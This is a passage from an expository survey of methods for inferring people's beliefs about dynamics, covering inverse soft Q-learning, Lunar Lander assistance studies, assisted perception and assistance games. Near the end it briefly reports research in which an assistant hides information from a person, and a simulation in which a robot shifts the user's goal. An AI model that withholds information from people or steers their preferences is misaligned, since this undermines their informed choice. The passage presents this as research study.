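Other economists have looked beyond choices for evidence about beliefs. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski argued that economists should ask people for their subjective probabilities in surveys. Victor Aguirregabiria and Arvind Magesan (2020) showed how to estimate firms' beliefs about their competitors without knowing the firms' profits in advance, provided that those beliefs are accurate in some situations. They applied the method to McDonald's and Burger King's decisions about where to open restaurants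 in Britain.

*Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) compares where college players say they aim with where they actually aim and where they should. It estimates the spread of a player's serves separately from the value of a serve at each landing point. The distinction matters because a player who aims badly may be wrong about his own accuracy or about what the receiver can return. Researchers could also ask players what share of points they expect to win with each serve. In the earlier example, they could then tell whether the server believed both serves won 48%, 41% or 38% of the time.

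## Learning a user's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks with known rewards

Researchers can know a task's reward because the rules set it, as in tennis, or because they assigned the task themselves in a laboratory. Reddy and colleagues use assigned tasks to estimate what people believe about the controls of a machine. Their method, inverse soft Q-learning, infers a user's internal dynamics model from her behaviour in these tasks. The observer can then use that model to infer what she wants in tasks where the reward is unknown.

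### Swapped buttons in a corridor

Suppose a user drives a cart along a corridor of five cells, starting in the middle. The left button moves the cart one cell left and the right button moves it one cell right, but she believes the opposite. Each press reduces her reward by 1, and pressing towards a wall leaves the cart in place. The session ends when the cart reaches the goal.

The goal is at the right end. With a temperature of 1 and no discounting, the soft Bellman equation implies she presses left 82.8% of the time in the middle cell, so the cart tends to drift left. Someone who understood the buttons and wanted to reach the left end would press left exactly as often there. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which plans with the true dynamics, therefore wrongly places the goal at the left end.

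An observer who knows where the goal is can conclude instead that she expects the left button to take her right. If the researchers move the goal to the left end and tell her so, she switches to pressing right 82.8% of the time. This also rules out that she simply likes the left button, because then she would favour it wherever the goal was.

### Fitting values and beliefs together

The method gives each task i its own Q-values, Qᵢ, because each task has a different reward rᵢ. It uses a single internal model B for all of them. For any guess at Qᵢ and B, the soft Bellman error is

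δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ_s′ B(s′ | s, a) [rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

where Vᵢ(s) = log Σ_b exp Qᵢ(s, b). If this error is 0 everywhere, Qᵢ contains the values that a softmax planner with beliefs B would compute for task i. The observer's problem is then to

maximise Σᵢ Σ log πᵢ(a | s), summed over the recorded actions,

subject to δᵢ(s, a) = 0 for every task, state and action.

The likelihood of the actions depends only on the Q-values. The constraint restricts B to beliefs that would produce those Q-values.

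Herman and colleagues' algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation again each time it changes the parameters, which is too slow when the states are continuous. Reddy and colleagues avoid this by replacing the constraint with a penalty, so that they can adjust the Q-values and the beliefs at the same time. They minimise

−Σᵢ Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σᵢ Σ_s,a δᵢ(s, a)²

where ρ is a fixed number that says how heavily Bellman errors count. If the user really plans as the model assumes, then with enough data her actual values and beliefs minimise both terms, whatever ρ is. Otherwise, ρ determines the compromise between fitting her actions and keeping the Q-values consistent with some set of beliefs.

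In the published reviews of Reddy and colleagues' paper, one reviewer called the penalty method used in this step simple but rather inefficient and unstable. Another thought it more honest to describe the formula as two competing costs, since the errors may never reach zero.

Rawat and Rust describe a related problem with Bellman errors in general. When γ is close to 1, Bellman errors can be small even if the errors in value are large. Adding a constant C to every value creates a Bellman error of only (1 − γ)C, and the change is harmless because it doesn't affect the user's preferences. But suppose γ is 0.99 and a fork leads to two regions that the user never leaves. Raising every value in one region by 0.5 and lowering every value in the other by 0.5 creates Bellman errors of only 0.005, but it changes the odds of her choice at the fork by a factor of about 2.7. With a weak penalty, the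 Q-values could therefore fit a preference that the estimated beliefs don't explain.

When states are continuous, nobody can check the Bellman error at all of them, so Reddy and colleagues check it at states and actions sampled by running a random policy in the real environment. A reviewer objected that the results could depend heavily on the choice of random policy. A random policy may rarely visit the states where the user's beliefs matter most.

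The other difficulty is that the average over next states becomes an integral. Reddy and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the user expects each action to have exactly one result. If g(s, a) is the next state the user expects, the error is Qᵢ(s, a) − rᵢ(s, a, g(s, a)) − γVᵢ(g(s, a)). The walker by the stream thinks the stones hold half the time, but this version can only represent her as sure of crossing or sure of falling in. One reviewer pointed out that people do seem to take uncertainty into account when they act.

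### Why one task is not enough

Beliefs other than the swapped ones could also make the corridor user press left when the goal is at the right end. For example, she might think the left button sends the cart straight to the right end from anywhere. The table shows which button she would favour in the middle cell under four possible internal models.

| Internal model | Goal at right end | Goal at left end | Goal one cell to the right |
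|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons work as labelled | Right | Left | Right |
| Buttons are swapped | Left | Right | Left |
| Left jumps to the right end, right works as labelled | Left | Neither | Right |
| Left jumps to the right end, right jumps to the left end | Left | Right | Neither |

The first goal rules out only the accurate model. The goal at the left end rules out the third model, because under that model neither button would get her there. To rule out the last model, the researchers have to choose a goal that a jumping cart could never reach.

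The degenerate models that fit the user's behaviour on a single task are those in which the button she chooses leads to the goal and the other does worse. Reddy and colleagues describe the problem slightly differently, saying that a single task can be explained by a model that always predicts the best next state, whatever the user does. But if she believed that, she would have no reason to prefer either button, and the softmax formula would give both buttons equal probability.

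Their main remedy is to record the user on several tasks and require one internal model to explain her behaviour in all of them. This assumes her beliefs stay the same from task to task. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) makes a similar assumption about people's planning errors and calls it strong. People probably plan the same way for variations of one task, but may use different rules of thumb in different tasks. Moving the goal along a corridor is a variation of one task, so the assumption is fairly safe there. It would be less safe for a driver recorded both on motorways and in car parks.

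Even many goals may not be enough to determine all of a user's beliefs. Suppose the corridor has only three cells, so that one press from the middle ends the session, and a failed press sends the cart the other way. One user thinks the left button works 90% of the time and the right button 50% of the time. Another thinks the left button works 50% of the time and the right button 90%. Both make the same choices with the goal at either end, because the choice depends only on the sum of the two probabilities. The beliefs of the user who thinks the buttons are swapped are easier to identify, because she thinks neither button ever works as labelled, and no other pair of probabilities has a sum of 0.

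The same difficulty appears on a larger scale in a grid of 49 cells with four actions. If the user could expect any action to lead to any cell, her internal model would have 9,408 free probabilities. Each goal provides at most 144 numbers, three for each of the other cells, so even using every cell as a goal would provide at most 7,056. The observer therefore needs further restrictions, such as the user being certain about what each action does.

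*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that an artificial agent's policy alone need not determine every transition probability. *General agents contain world models* (2025) recovers the real dynamics, rather than the agent's subjective model of them, from the agent's policy.

### The action-intent prior

The second remedy assumes that the user confuses one real action with another. If c is an action she might have in mind when she takes action a, her internal model is

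B(s′ | s, a) = Σ_c T(s′ | s, c) f(c | s, a)

where f(c | s, a) is the probability that she means c. For the corridor user, f(right | s, left) is 1 in every cell.

This action-intent prior excludes both jumping models, because no real button makes the cart jump. A single goal at the right end is then enough to show that she expects the left button to move the cart right more often than the right button does. In the 49-cell grid, the prior reduces the number of free probabilities from 9,408 to 588.

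This prior works only if the observer knows the true dynamics and the user's mistake is about which control does what. It can't represent someone who thinks each press moves the cart two cells, or who has mistaken ideas about inertia, because no real action has the effects she expects.

A reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper suggested a more direct way to use the same idea. The observer could work out what a well-informed user would do in each state, then count which actions the real user takes instead. In the corridor, this would quickly show that she presses left whenever a well-informed user would press right.

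### Tests on simulated users

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method in a 7-by-7 grid where a simulated user tried to reach a target, which could be any of the 49 cells. The reward included a large bonus for reaching the target, a large penalty for leaving the grid and a smaller reward for getting closer. One user had the labels of the four moves scrambled in the same way everywhere. For another, the scrambling differed between parts of the grid, so that "left" might mean down in the top half and right in the bottom half. The researchers recorded 1,000 demonstrations for each training task.

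Reddy and colleagues measured how accurately the recovered model predicted the next state the user expected. Accuracy rose with the number of training tasks and was higher for the user whose labels were scrambled in the same way everywhere. The action-intent prior also helped with that user, but its effect was mixed for the other. They attribute the mixed effect to beliefs that are severely biased away from reality. That explanation is incomplete because f can differ from cell to cell, so the prior can represent both users perfectly.

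The second test used continuous states. A simulated user who didn't understand inertia had to move a point to a target in a square using four arrow keys. The idea for this misconception came from a 1981 study in which people's judgments about moving objects were closer to the medieval theory of impetus than to Newton's physics. In the real environment, each key press changed the point's velocity, but the user believed that it changed the position directly and that the point would not keep drifting. As a result, the point overshot the target and swung back and forth around it, or left the square.

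With 49 targets and 1,000 demonstrations for each, the method correctly recovered her belief that velocity doesn't carry over and that the keys move the point directly. The researchers restricted the internal model's eight parameters to values between 0 and 1, and all eight recovered values were either 0 or 1. The test is easier than it looks because the correct values are at these limits, so an estimate that would otherwise overshoot stops at exactly the right answer. A user who expected half of the velocity to carry over would have been a harder case.

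The simulated users in both tests had fixed beliefs and planned nearly optimally under them, so the tests can't show whether people do the same.

### Learning rewards from misguided demonstrations

Reddy and colleagues also used the grid to test whether knowing a user's beliefs helps to recover what she wants. They used the scrambling that was the same everywhere and treated the reward in each test task as unknown. They ran maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning once with the true dynamics and once with the internal model learned from other tasks. They scored each recovered reward by how much of the true reward its best policy collected.

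The method failed to learn the right rewards when it used the true dynamics, but succeeded with the learned internal model across ten random tasks with ten random seeds each. The researchers report these results only as curves.

A reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper thought it unfair to compare a method that allows for false beliefs with one that assumes there are none, and asked for a comparison with a method that learns both the rewards and the dynamics. The published paper tests such a method, a variant of SERD, which did better than random but much worse than inverse soft Q-learning.

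The comparison is still uneven, because inverse soft Q-learning had already been trained on the user's behaviour in tasks with known rewards, while the SERD variant had to learn the rewards as well. Much of the gap probably comes from this extra information. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm could in principle run without known rewards, but that in practice this usually makes the correct internal model too hard to learn. So the experiment is good evidence that known-reward tasks are worth collecting, but weaker evidence that one algorithm is better than the other.

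Another reviewer questioned how often anyone would need this procedure, since the user must be willing to demonstrate several tasks with known rewards and must have beliefs that are far from the truth. One suggestion made during review was to test it on people by adding a second objective, such as hovering, to the Lunar Lander game in the paper's user study. In the published study people only land, so the evidence for better reward learning comes entirely from simulation.

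### Known rewards and fixed beliefs

A person who is told the goal may still value it more or less than the observer's formula assumes. One reviewer asked how researchers would get a real person to maximise a given reward in the way the model assumes. This matters because the method fixes the temperature at 1, so the size of the reward determines how consistently she should act.

Suppose the observer assumes that reaching the goal in the three-cell corridor is worth 4 to the user. A user who knows that the buttons always work should then press the correct one 98.2% of the time. If she cares only a quarter as much as the observer assumes, she will press it 73.1% of the time. The observer will mistake her lack of interest for a false belief about the buttons, for instance that each works only 62.5% of the time.

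Reddy and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the true dynamics or has learned them separately. The basic fit does not use the true dynamics directly, but the action-intent prior and any attempt to correct the user's actions depend on them.

The user's beliefs must stay the same throughout the recordings. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a robot and still finds it unintuitive, but a reviewer found the assumption puzzling in the grid experiment. A user who repeatedly sees "left" move her down should learn what the key does, and if she still presses the wrong key after that, the cause may be slow reactions rather than a false belief. The reviewer asked whether the researchers had avoided this problem by asking for single actions without revealing their consequences, a precaution like the one Shaheen and colleagues later took.

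Reddy and colleagues mention that a user may know the real dynamics but find them too complicated to plan with. For example, she might know that a heavy cart keeps rolling but plan as if it stopped at once, because the simpler calculation is good enough. The method would recover the model she plans with, which may differ from the one she would describe if asked.

Finally, the internal models are small. Reddy and colleagues put the limit at seven parameters for continuous tasks, although their simulated task with the arrow keys has eight. They say larger models would need better ways of choosing among beliefs that fit equally well. In the Lunar Lander study, they had no formula for the game's physics and fitted weights on 100 random settings of seven parameters.

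### Methods that relax these limits

Neither Gong and Zhang's method nor Wei and colleagues' method needs known rewards, and the latter also works with continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint. Wei and colleagues argue that inverse soft Q-learning is hard to adapt to such actions, while Reddy and colleagues think existing sampling methods would make this possible. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) infers both the rewards and the beliefs of agents that see only part of their situation, and tests the method on a simulated agent.

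*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) instead infers the reward from a person's choices between pairs of unfinished robot runs. The person judges each run by the reward collected so far and by how promising the robot's final position looks, which depends on her beliefs about what the robot can do. In one simulation, two people wanted the robot to reach the same place but had very different beliefs about how it could get there. For example, one didn't think it could move through walls. Their choices differed, but the method recovered the same reward from both sets. This addresses the problem of misguided demonstrations without any tasks with known rewards, but it relies on an accurate model of how people judge unfinished runs.

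In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) allow a person's beliefs to change while she is being watched. They treat her internal model as a set of numbers that she updates after each observation she makes, and train a neural network to predict the updates. They train it by maximising the probability of her recorded actions, given the beliefs it predicts she holds at each moment.

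In general, this would mean solving a new planning problem at every time step. Tian and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the person expects linear dynamics and has a quadratic reward, so the penalty for missing a target grows with the square of the distance from it. Her values then have an exact formula. These assumptions allow a narrower range of beliefs and goals than inverse soft Q-learning does.

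The researchers tested the method on simulated people learning to steady a spacecraft or to control a robot arm that lagged in one direction. Some simulated people learned a little from every observation, while others ignored small surprises. In both cases, as the network got better at predicting actions, it also got better at predicting the person's changing beliefs. With real people, the researchers had no direct measurement of those beliefs, so they judged them by how close the person's actions came to the best ones.

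The observer still knew the objective in these experiments. In separate simulations, Tian and colleagues let a person's goals or preferences change instead of her beliefs about the robot's physics, which were accurate. They did not test a person whose beliefs changed along with her goals or preferences.

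## Using an inferred internal model to assist a person

A computer that sits between a user and a machine can use an estimate of the user's beliefs to make the machine do what she expected. In the work below, a program helps a person, whereas in "assisted reinforcement learning" the program receives the help. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) defines that term as any technique that gives a learning program information from outside its environment, such as advice, demonstrations or extra rewards. In one of the paper's examples, Randløv and Alstrøm taught a program to ride a bicycle to a target by rewarding it for cycling in the right direction, so that it didn't have to reach the target by luck before it could learn anything. Their method needs no model of anyone's beliefs.

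### Carrying out the move the user expected

Reddy and colleagues call their method internal-to-real dynamics transfer. It uses the internal dynamics model B that they estimated from tasks with known rewards. When the user takes action aᴴ in state s, the system works out which next state she expects, then executes the action most likely to produce it in reality:

a = argmin_a D_KL( B(s′ | s, aᴴ) ‖ T(s′ | s, a) )

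D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_s′ B log(B/T). It is 0 when the two distributions are equal, and large when the real action rarely leads where the user expects to go. The corridor user with the swapped buttons presses left and expects to move right, so the system presses right for her. It can do this without inferring her goal, which is an advantage over methods that must infer the goal first.

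If the physics are deterministic, the divergence is infinite unless the two predictions match exactly, so a practical system has to measure the distance between them instead. Suppose a spacecraft is falling at 4 metres per second. In each time step, gravity adds 2 to that speed and the engine, when on, subtracts 2.5. The player believes the game runs at a quarter of its real speed, so she leaves the engine off and expects the spacecraft to be falling at 4.5 after the next step. It would actually be falling at 6 with the engine off and at 3.5 with it on. Because 3.5 is closer to 4.5, the system fires the engine, although she didn't ask for it.

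The system matches the machine's actions to the user's expectations one step at a time. If those expectations are far from anything the machine can do, the system can only pick the closest action, and it cannot check whether a series of such actions leads where she wants to go.

### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be at any of nine sites, which gave nine tasks with known rewards. After some practice, each participant played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first. Because some people had assistance before they had been recorded playing alone, the researchers fitted each person's model to the unassisted rounds of earlier participants. They checked afterwards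 that the person's own unassisted rounds led to the same model.

The fitted model had a slower game speed than the real game. Unassisted players often hit the ground, as if they underestimated gravity, and their actions would have been closer to ideal in a game with weaker forces and slower motion. Game speed mattered much more than the other six physical parameters, so the researchers also searched over speed alone, with the rest at their default values.

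With assistance, participants landed successfully more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33), with p below 0.0001 for both. These are very clear differences for 12 people, although the paper shows the rates themselves only in graphs. The lander's average speed fell by 30%. The number of actions per minute rose from 18 to 84, and Reddy and colleagues think that this quick switching between thrusters helped players to keep the lander stable. (If the count includes engine firings that the system chose, some of the quickness was the system's.)

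Participants also rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for "my actions were carried out". That row is odd because the unassisted game carried out every action exactly, while the assisted game could replace some. Participants seem to have judged by what the lander did rather than which thruster fired. They still crashed a fair amount with assistance (last row).

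### A false belief or a slow reaction?

Reddy and colleagues say the improvement gives them confidence that the recovered model is accurate. This seems too strong, because assistance made the lander move more slowly, and a slower, steadier game is easier for anyone, whatever they believe about gravity.

Slow reactions could also explain the fitted model. Suppose a player understands the physics perfectly but responds a quarter of a second late. If the lander is falling at 4 metres per second, she acts on a position that is a metre out of date. At quarter speed, the error would be only 25 centimetres. Her actions therefore suit the slower game better, and an observer who ignores the delay will conclude that she believes the game is slow. Golub and colleagues included the monkey's visual delay in their method, but Reddy and colleagues leave such delays out.

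Different participants' data led to the same model, but this doesn't show that they shared a misconception, since they may all have had slow reactions. The search also reveals little about what players believed, because it varied only the speed of the game. A player who misjudged the engine's power might also have been classified as misjudging the speed.

The study compared assistance only with no assistance. A third condition could slow the game down for everyone without modelling anyone's beliefs. If players did as well in that condition as they did with assistance, the inferred model would have added nothing to their control. A more direct test would be to freeze the screen in mid-flight and ask players where the lander will be a second later. Players who hold the fitted belief should underestimate how far it will fall, whereas players who are just slow to react should get it about right.

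Knowing which explanation is correct matters for training, because a lesson on gravity won't help a player whose problem is her reaction time. It may not matter to a player who only wants to land safely.

### Changing what the user sees

Internal-to-real transfer assumes that the user sees the situation correctly but misunderstands the controls. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) instead assumes that the user knows how to act in any given state but misjudges which state she is in. The system therefore changes her display rather than her actions.

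A user who reasons correctly about what she can't see directly would update her belief state b, after taking action a and observing o, by the rule

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where O is the probability of that observation in each state. The sum predicts where her action has taken her, and O then favours the states in which she would be likely to see what she now sees. To represent a faulty update, the researchers put adjustable numbers θ into O, for example to make her ignore certain objects. (For tasks with images, they use a neural network in place of this formula.) The probability that she takes action a is then

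Σ_s π(a | s) b_θ(s)

where π is a near-optimal policy for her task. After each round, the system asks what she was trying to do, computes π, and looks for the θ that makes her actions most probable. Like the 2018 method, this needs known goals for fitting but not for helping. To help, the system picks the display that would bring her belief state, as predicted by the fitted model, closest to its own.

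The action formula leaves out the common behaviour of pausing to gather information. If a user is unsure whether the exit is to her left or right, the formula predicts that she will go left half the time and right half the time, but a real person may stop and look around. The method cannot represent this pause, so it might attribute the pause to a strange belief.

The best test of belief recovery was a navigation task on a 5-by-5 grid. Twelve participants had to work out where they were from messages about objects in front of them, using a map that the researchers had deliberately left some objects off, so messages about those objects were useless. The system started with full weight on these messages and learned from participants' moves that the weight should be 0. It then switched to describing landmarks that were on the map and appeared in only one place, and participants moved towards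 their goals faster than without help (F(1,11) = 18.02, p < 0.01).

Here the researchers knew the right answer for real people because they had created the gap in the map themselves. But they had to combine data from several participants, and they recovered only one number, between 0 and 1. The correct value was at the end of the allowed range, as it was for the simulated user who didn't understand inertia.

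In two other tasks, the researchers assumed the user's limitation instead of inferring it. In one, a driving game, the video froze for about a quarter of a second at a time, and the system filled the gaps with predicted images. This greatly improved people's driving (F(1,11) = 41.01, p < 0.001). In the other, people identified handwritten digits from one row of pixels at a time. They were right 74.2% of the time when the system chose the rows and 71.7% when the rows came in random order.

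The fourth task was another version of Lunar Lander, in which players used the side thrusters to keep the craft level. In the fitted models, players underestimated small tilts, so the system made the tilt indicator lean further than the lander did, by a different amount for each player. The average tilt fell (F(1,11) = 6.30, p < 0.05). Everyone played the assisted rounds second, so practice may have contributed, although performance improved sharply when the assistance began.

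The 2018 study attributed poor landings to players' mistaken idea of the game's physics, while the 2020 study attributed them to misreading the lander's tilt. Both explanations led to assistance that worked. The tasks differed and players may well have had both problems, but neither study tested the other's explanation. An exaggerated tilt indicator would also help a player who reads the tilt correctly but corrects it too timidly.

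Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether more accurate beliefs caused the improvements, because they could measure beliefs only in simulated users. For a simulated user navigating a house, the system raised the success rate from 73% to 100% and cut the average journey from 71 steps to 39. The geometric mean of the probability the user assigned to its true position rose from about 18% to about 49%.

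The method also assumes that users keep reading the display the same way after the system starts to change it. A pilot who discovers that her tilt indicator exaggerates may start to correct for the exaggeration. Reddy and colleagues expect such adaptation will usually improve performance, but a user who corrected for the exaggeration completely would gain nothing from it.

### Inferring how beliefs change with practice

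Assistance can also aim to correct the user's internal model, so that she no longer needs help. This requires estimating how she learns as well as what she believes now. Tian and colleagues use their neural network to predict how her beliefs will change, and plan robot movements meant to bring those beliefs close to the truth, with a penalty for departing from her commands.

Suppose a robot arm drifts 1.5 cm to the left at every step. The user initially expects no drift, and each step moves her expectation a fifth of the way towards what she sees. After three steps she expects a drift of 0.73 cm. If the robot exaggerates the drift to 3 cm, she expects 1.46 cm after three steps, which is almost right. Learning that much from the real drift would take about 17 steps. But if the robot keeps exaggerating, she will end up expecting 3 cm, so stopping at the right time requires a good model of how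 she learns.

Tian and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that people steered with finger movements in front of a webcam while software made it drift to one side. The researchers inferred an average learning rule from 12 people who learned without help, then recruited 10 others to steer the arm around four targets, both with and without teaching. The robot did exaggerate the drift at first. Participants' commands were closer to optimal when the robot taught them (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001).

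However, participants reported no significant difference in how well they performed (p = 0.689) or how well they understood the robot (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that a few minutes with each robot were too short for people to notice a benefit. Alternatively, participants may have been reacting to the robot without learning much about it. A person who sees the arm veer further off course will steer harder against it, whatever she believes about the cause. The researchers raise this objection to earlier work on robots that influence people, but it also applies to their own measure. Better steering that lasted after the teaching stopped would be stronger evidence that participants' internal models had changed.

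Other errors can also distort the inferred learning rule. Tian and colleagues warn that if a person has a bias, such as shortsightedness, that their planner leaves out, the neural network will adjust its estimate of her beliefs to compensate. The robot may then teach her to correct a misconception she never had.

In one of their simulations, the robot changed what the user wanted. She planned to put an object in one of three trays, and only the robot could detect which tray had enough room. It pushed hard towards that tray early on, until she made that tray her goal. An observer who inferred her reward from her later behaviour would partly be measuring the robot's influence.

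### Assistance games

Most recent theory about helpful machines focuses on what the person wants. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows its parameters. The assistant must infer them from the person's actions while helping. Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) introduced these games, which the 2016 paper called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

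Until recently, researchers could solve only tiny examples, with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant that helps a Minecraft player finish a house without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the player wants. An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm gave almost no help, probably because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to do nothing. The new algorithm uses one neural network to predict rewards and the player's next actions, and searches ahead through these predictions to plan the assistant's moves.

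A simulated player working alone completed 70.8% of the house with 200 actions. With the assistant, the house was 79.8% complete after 158 actions by the player. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one extra block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest.

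An assistance game has a single transition function, T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), where aᴴ is the person's action and aᴿ is the assistant's. If the assistant assumes that the person plans with this function, it assumes rational expectations. This assumption is fairly safe for placing blocks in Minecraft but less safe for landing a spacecraft.

Even with a player who has perfectly accurate beliefs, an assistant can fail to learn the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with four blocks. A person wants a two-by-two square, but the robot thinks there is only a 25% chance of that and a 75% chance that she wants an L. Two blocks are already stacked. If she wants the square, the only good move is to put a block at the side. If she wants the L, she could equally well put one at the side or on top. She puts it at the side, and Bayes' rule gives the square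 a probability of

(1 × 0.25) / (1 × 0.25 + ½ × 0.75) = 0.4

The robot still favours the L and puts the last block on top. If she had put a block on top herself, that would have been even stronger evidence for the L, so nothing she could do would have stopped the robot. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because she already makes no mistakes in this calculation.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses her moves partly to inform it. Under that assumption, someone who wanted the L would put her block on top, so a block at the side must mean that she wants the square. They prove that in a certain class of games this lets the robot identify the goal after one move. But the robot's response is one of the consequences of her action, so her internal dynamics model now includes expectations about that response, which may be right or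 wrong. The method works as intended if she expects the robot to read her moves as messages, or at least happens to act as if she did.

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) consider a person who can see only part of the situation. They prove that she can form calibrated beliefs, so that things she thinks 70% likely happen 70% of the time, if she knows the assistant's policy and the full specification of the game, including its true dynamics. Instead of knowing the policy, she can have a calibrated prior over the possible policies. Her beliefs then stay calibrated even if the assistant hides things from her, because she can allow for what it tends to hide. In the tilt experiment, by contrast, the method assumed that users would go on reading the altered indicator in their usual way.

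Emmons and colleagues also show that an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may have reason to hide information from her, for example if her choices are softmax-rational. Suppose option A is better than option B by 8 on some days and by 1 on others, equally often. At temperature 1, a person who knows which kind of day it is will choose B by mistake on about 13.5% of days, nearly always when the difference is small. If she doesn't know, she compares the averages, which differ by 4.5, and chooses B on only 1.1% of days. Hiding the information helps her if the softmax formula describes real errors. If she sometimes chooses B for good reasons of her own, hiding it only takes a choice away from her.

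None of these three studies infers what the person believes about the dynamics. If the corridor user pressed left intending to go right, an assistant that wrongly assumed her beliefs about the dynamics were correct would take her further left.

Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated player partly avoids this problem because it learned to imitate recorded play, and imitation doesn't require the player to understand the game. If the recordings came from people whose goals were known and whose buttons had been swapped, the simulated player would press the wrong buttons too, and an assistant trained with it could learn what those presses mean. This would work as long as people kept making the same mistake. To predict what a user will do after somebody explains the buttons to her, the assistant would need information about what she had believed about them.

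## Agents that see only part of the world: inverse rational control

An animal looking for food often can't see whether any is there. It has to keep updating a guess and decide when the guess is good enough to act on. Most of the methods described so far don't model this guess, because they assume the agent can see its full situation.

Xaq Pitkow and his colleagues at Baylor College of Medicine and Rice University developed inverse rational control for agents that see only part of the world. The method is meant to infer, from one record of behaviour, what an agent wants, how it thinks the world works, and what it believed at each moment. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, Pitkow defines "rational" in this context as "optimal but for the wrong model".

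### Two boxes of hidden food

*Inverse Rational Control* tests the method on a simulated animal that forages at two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box. At each step the animal can stay where it is, walk towards a box or a resting place between them, or press a button to open the box beside it. A helping of food adds 1 to the animal's reward, a press subtracts 0.3 and each step of walking subtracts 0.2. Each box has a coloured light that tends to be redder when there is food inside.

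This is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives an observation o instead of seeing the state. The agent updates its belief state b by the rule from the work on altered displays, with its internal dynamics model B in place of the true dynamics:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ_s B(s′ | s, a) b(s)

O, the probability of that observation in each state, is also the agent's own estimate and may be wrong.

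A single box either contains food or is empty. In the simulation's first box, food appears in an empty box with probability 0.15 at each step and disappears from a full one with probability 0.05. The animal believes these probabilities are 0.20 and 0.10. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a light with only two colours. The light is red 60% of the time when the box contains food and 40% of the time when it is empty, but the animal believes these figures are 66% and 42%. The table gives the probability of food according to an observer who knows the true numbers and according to the animal.

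| | With the true numbers | With the animal's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a press empties the box | 0% | 0% |
| One step later, before looking at the light | 15% | 20% |
| The light is red | 21% | 28% |
| Another step later, before looking | 32% | 40% |
| The light is red again | 41% | 51% |

The animal's 28%, for example, is 0.20 × 0.66 / (0.20 × 0.66 + 0.80 × 0.42).

To plan, the animal treats its belief as the state:

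Q(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, a) V(b′)

Here P(o | b, a) is the probability the animal assigns to each observation, and b′ is the belief it would then hold. An animal that plans this way may wait a step to look at the light again, a choice that the action formula in the work on altered displays could not represent. The animal chooses actions by the softmax formula with a temperature of 0.2. V is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the animal takes each action, so the animal allows for its own future mistakes when it plans. Unlike the soft-Bellman planner, it gets no entropy bonus.

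### The world's parameters and the animal's

This simulation has two sets of parameters. The world's parameters, φ, determine when food appears and which colour the light shows. The animal's parameters, θ, are its own versions of the world's parameters, together with its costs and rewards, and they determine how its beliefs change and what it does. The researchers set φ themselves, so only θ is unknown.

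The log-probability of a recorded run is a sum in which some terms depend only on φ and the others only on θ. Once the observer knows everything the animal saw and did, the φ terms are constants and drop out of the fit. The terms that matter are

log π(aₜ | bₜ; θ) + log P(bₜ₊₁ | bₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁; θ)

added over all steps. They score the animal's choices and the changes in its belief, but nobody records the beliefs. The researchers deal with this by expectation maximisation, the algorithm that Golub and colleagues used for their monkeys' predicted cursor positions. Its two alternating steps are:

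1. Starting from a guess at θ, the observer works out how probable each belief is at each moment, given the animal's whole record of observations and actions. To make this feasible, the researchers divide the range of beliefs into bins.
2. The observer adjusts θ to make the choices and the changes in belief more probable on average. This step needs the slope of every Q-value with respect to every parameter, which the researchers obtain by solving a set of linear equations.

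The result includes the observer's probability distribution over the animal's beliefs, which are themselves probability distributions. If the animal updated its beliefs exactly, the observer's distribution would be a single path of beliefs, but the researchers let beliefs drift a little between neighbouring bins.

All of this requires the observer to know what the animal senses. That is reasonable for a light on a box, but much less so for the animal's sense of its own speed.

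### Optimism and an expensive button

In *Inverse Rational Control*, the researchers recorded 5,000 steps of behaviour from the simulated animal with the false beliefs given above. The estimated parameters came close to the real ones, and the inferred beliefs correlated strongly with the animal's. A second simulated animal with the estimated parameters pressed, walked and rested about as often as the first.

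*Inverse POMDP* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) gives the numbers for a simpler version without lights. The food rates the animal assumed in that test were the same as the world's, so the test shows how precisely the method recovers parameters but not whether it can detect a false belief.

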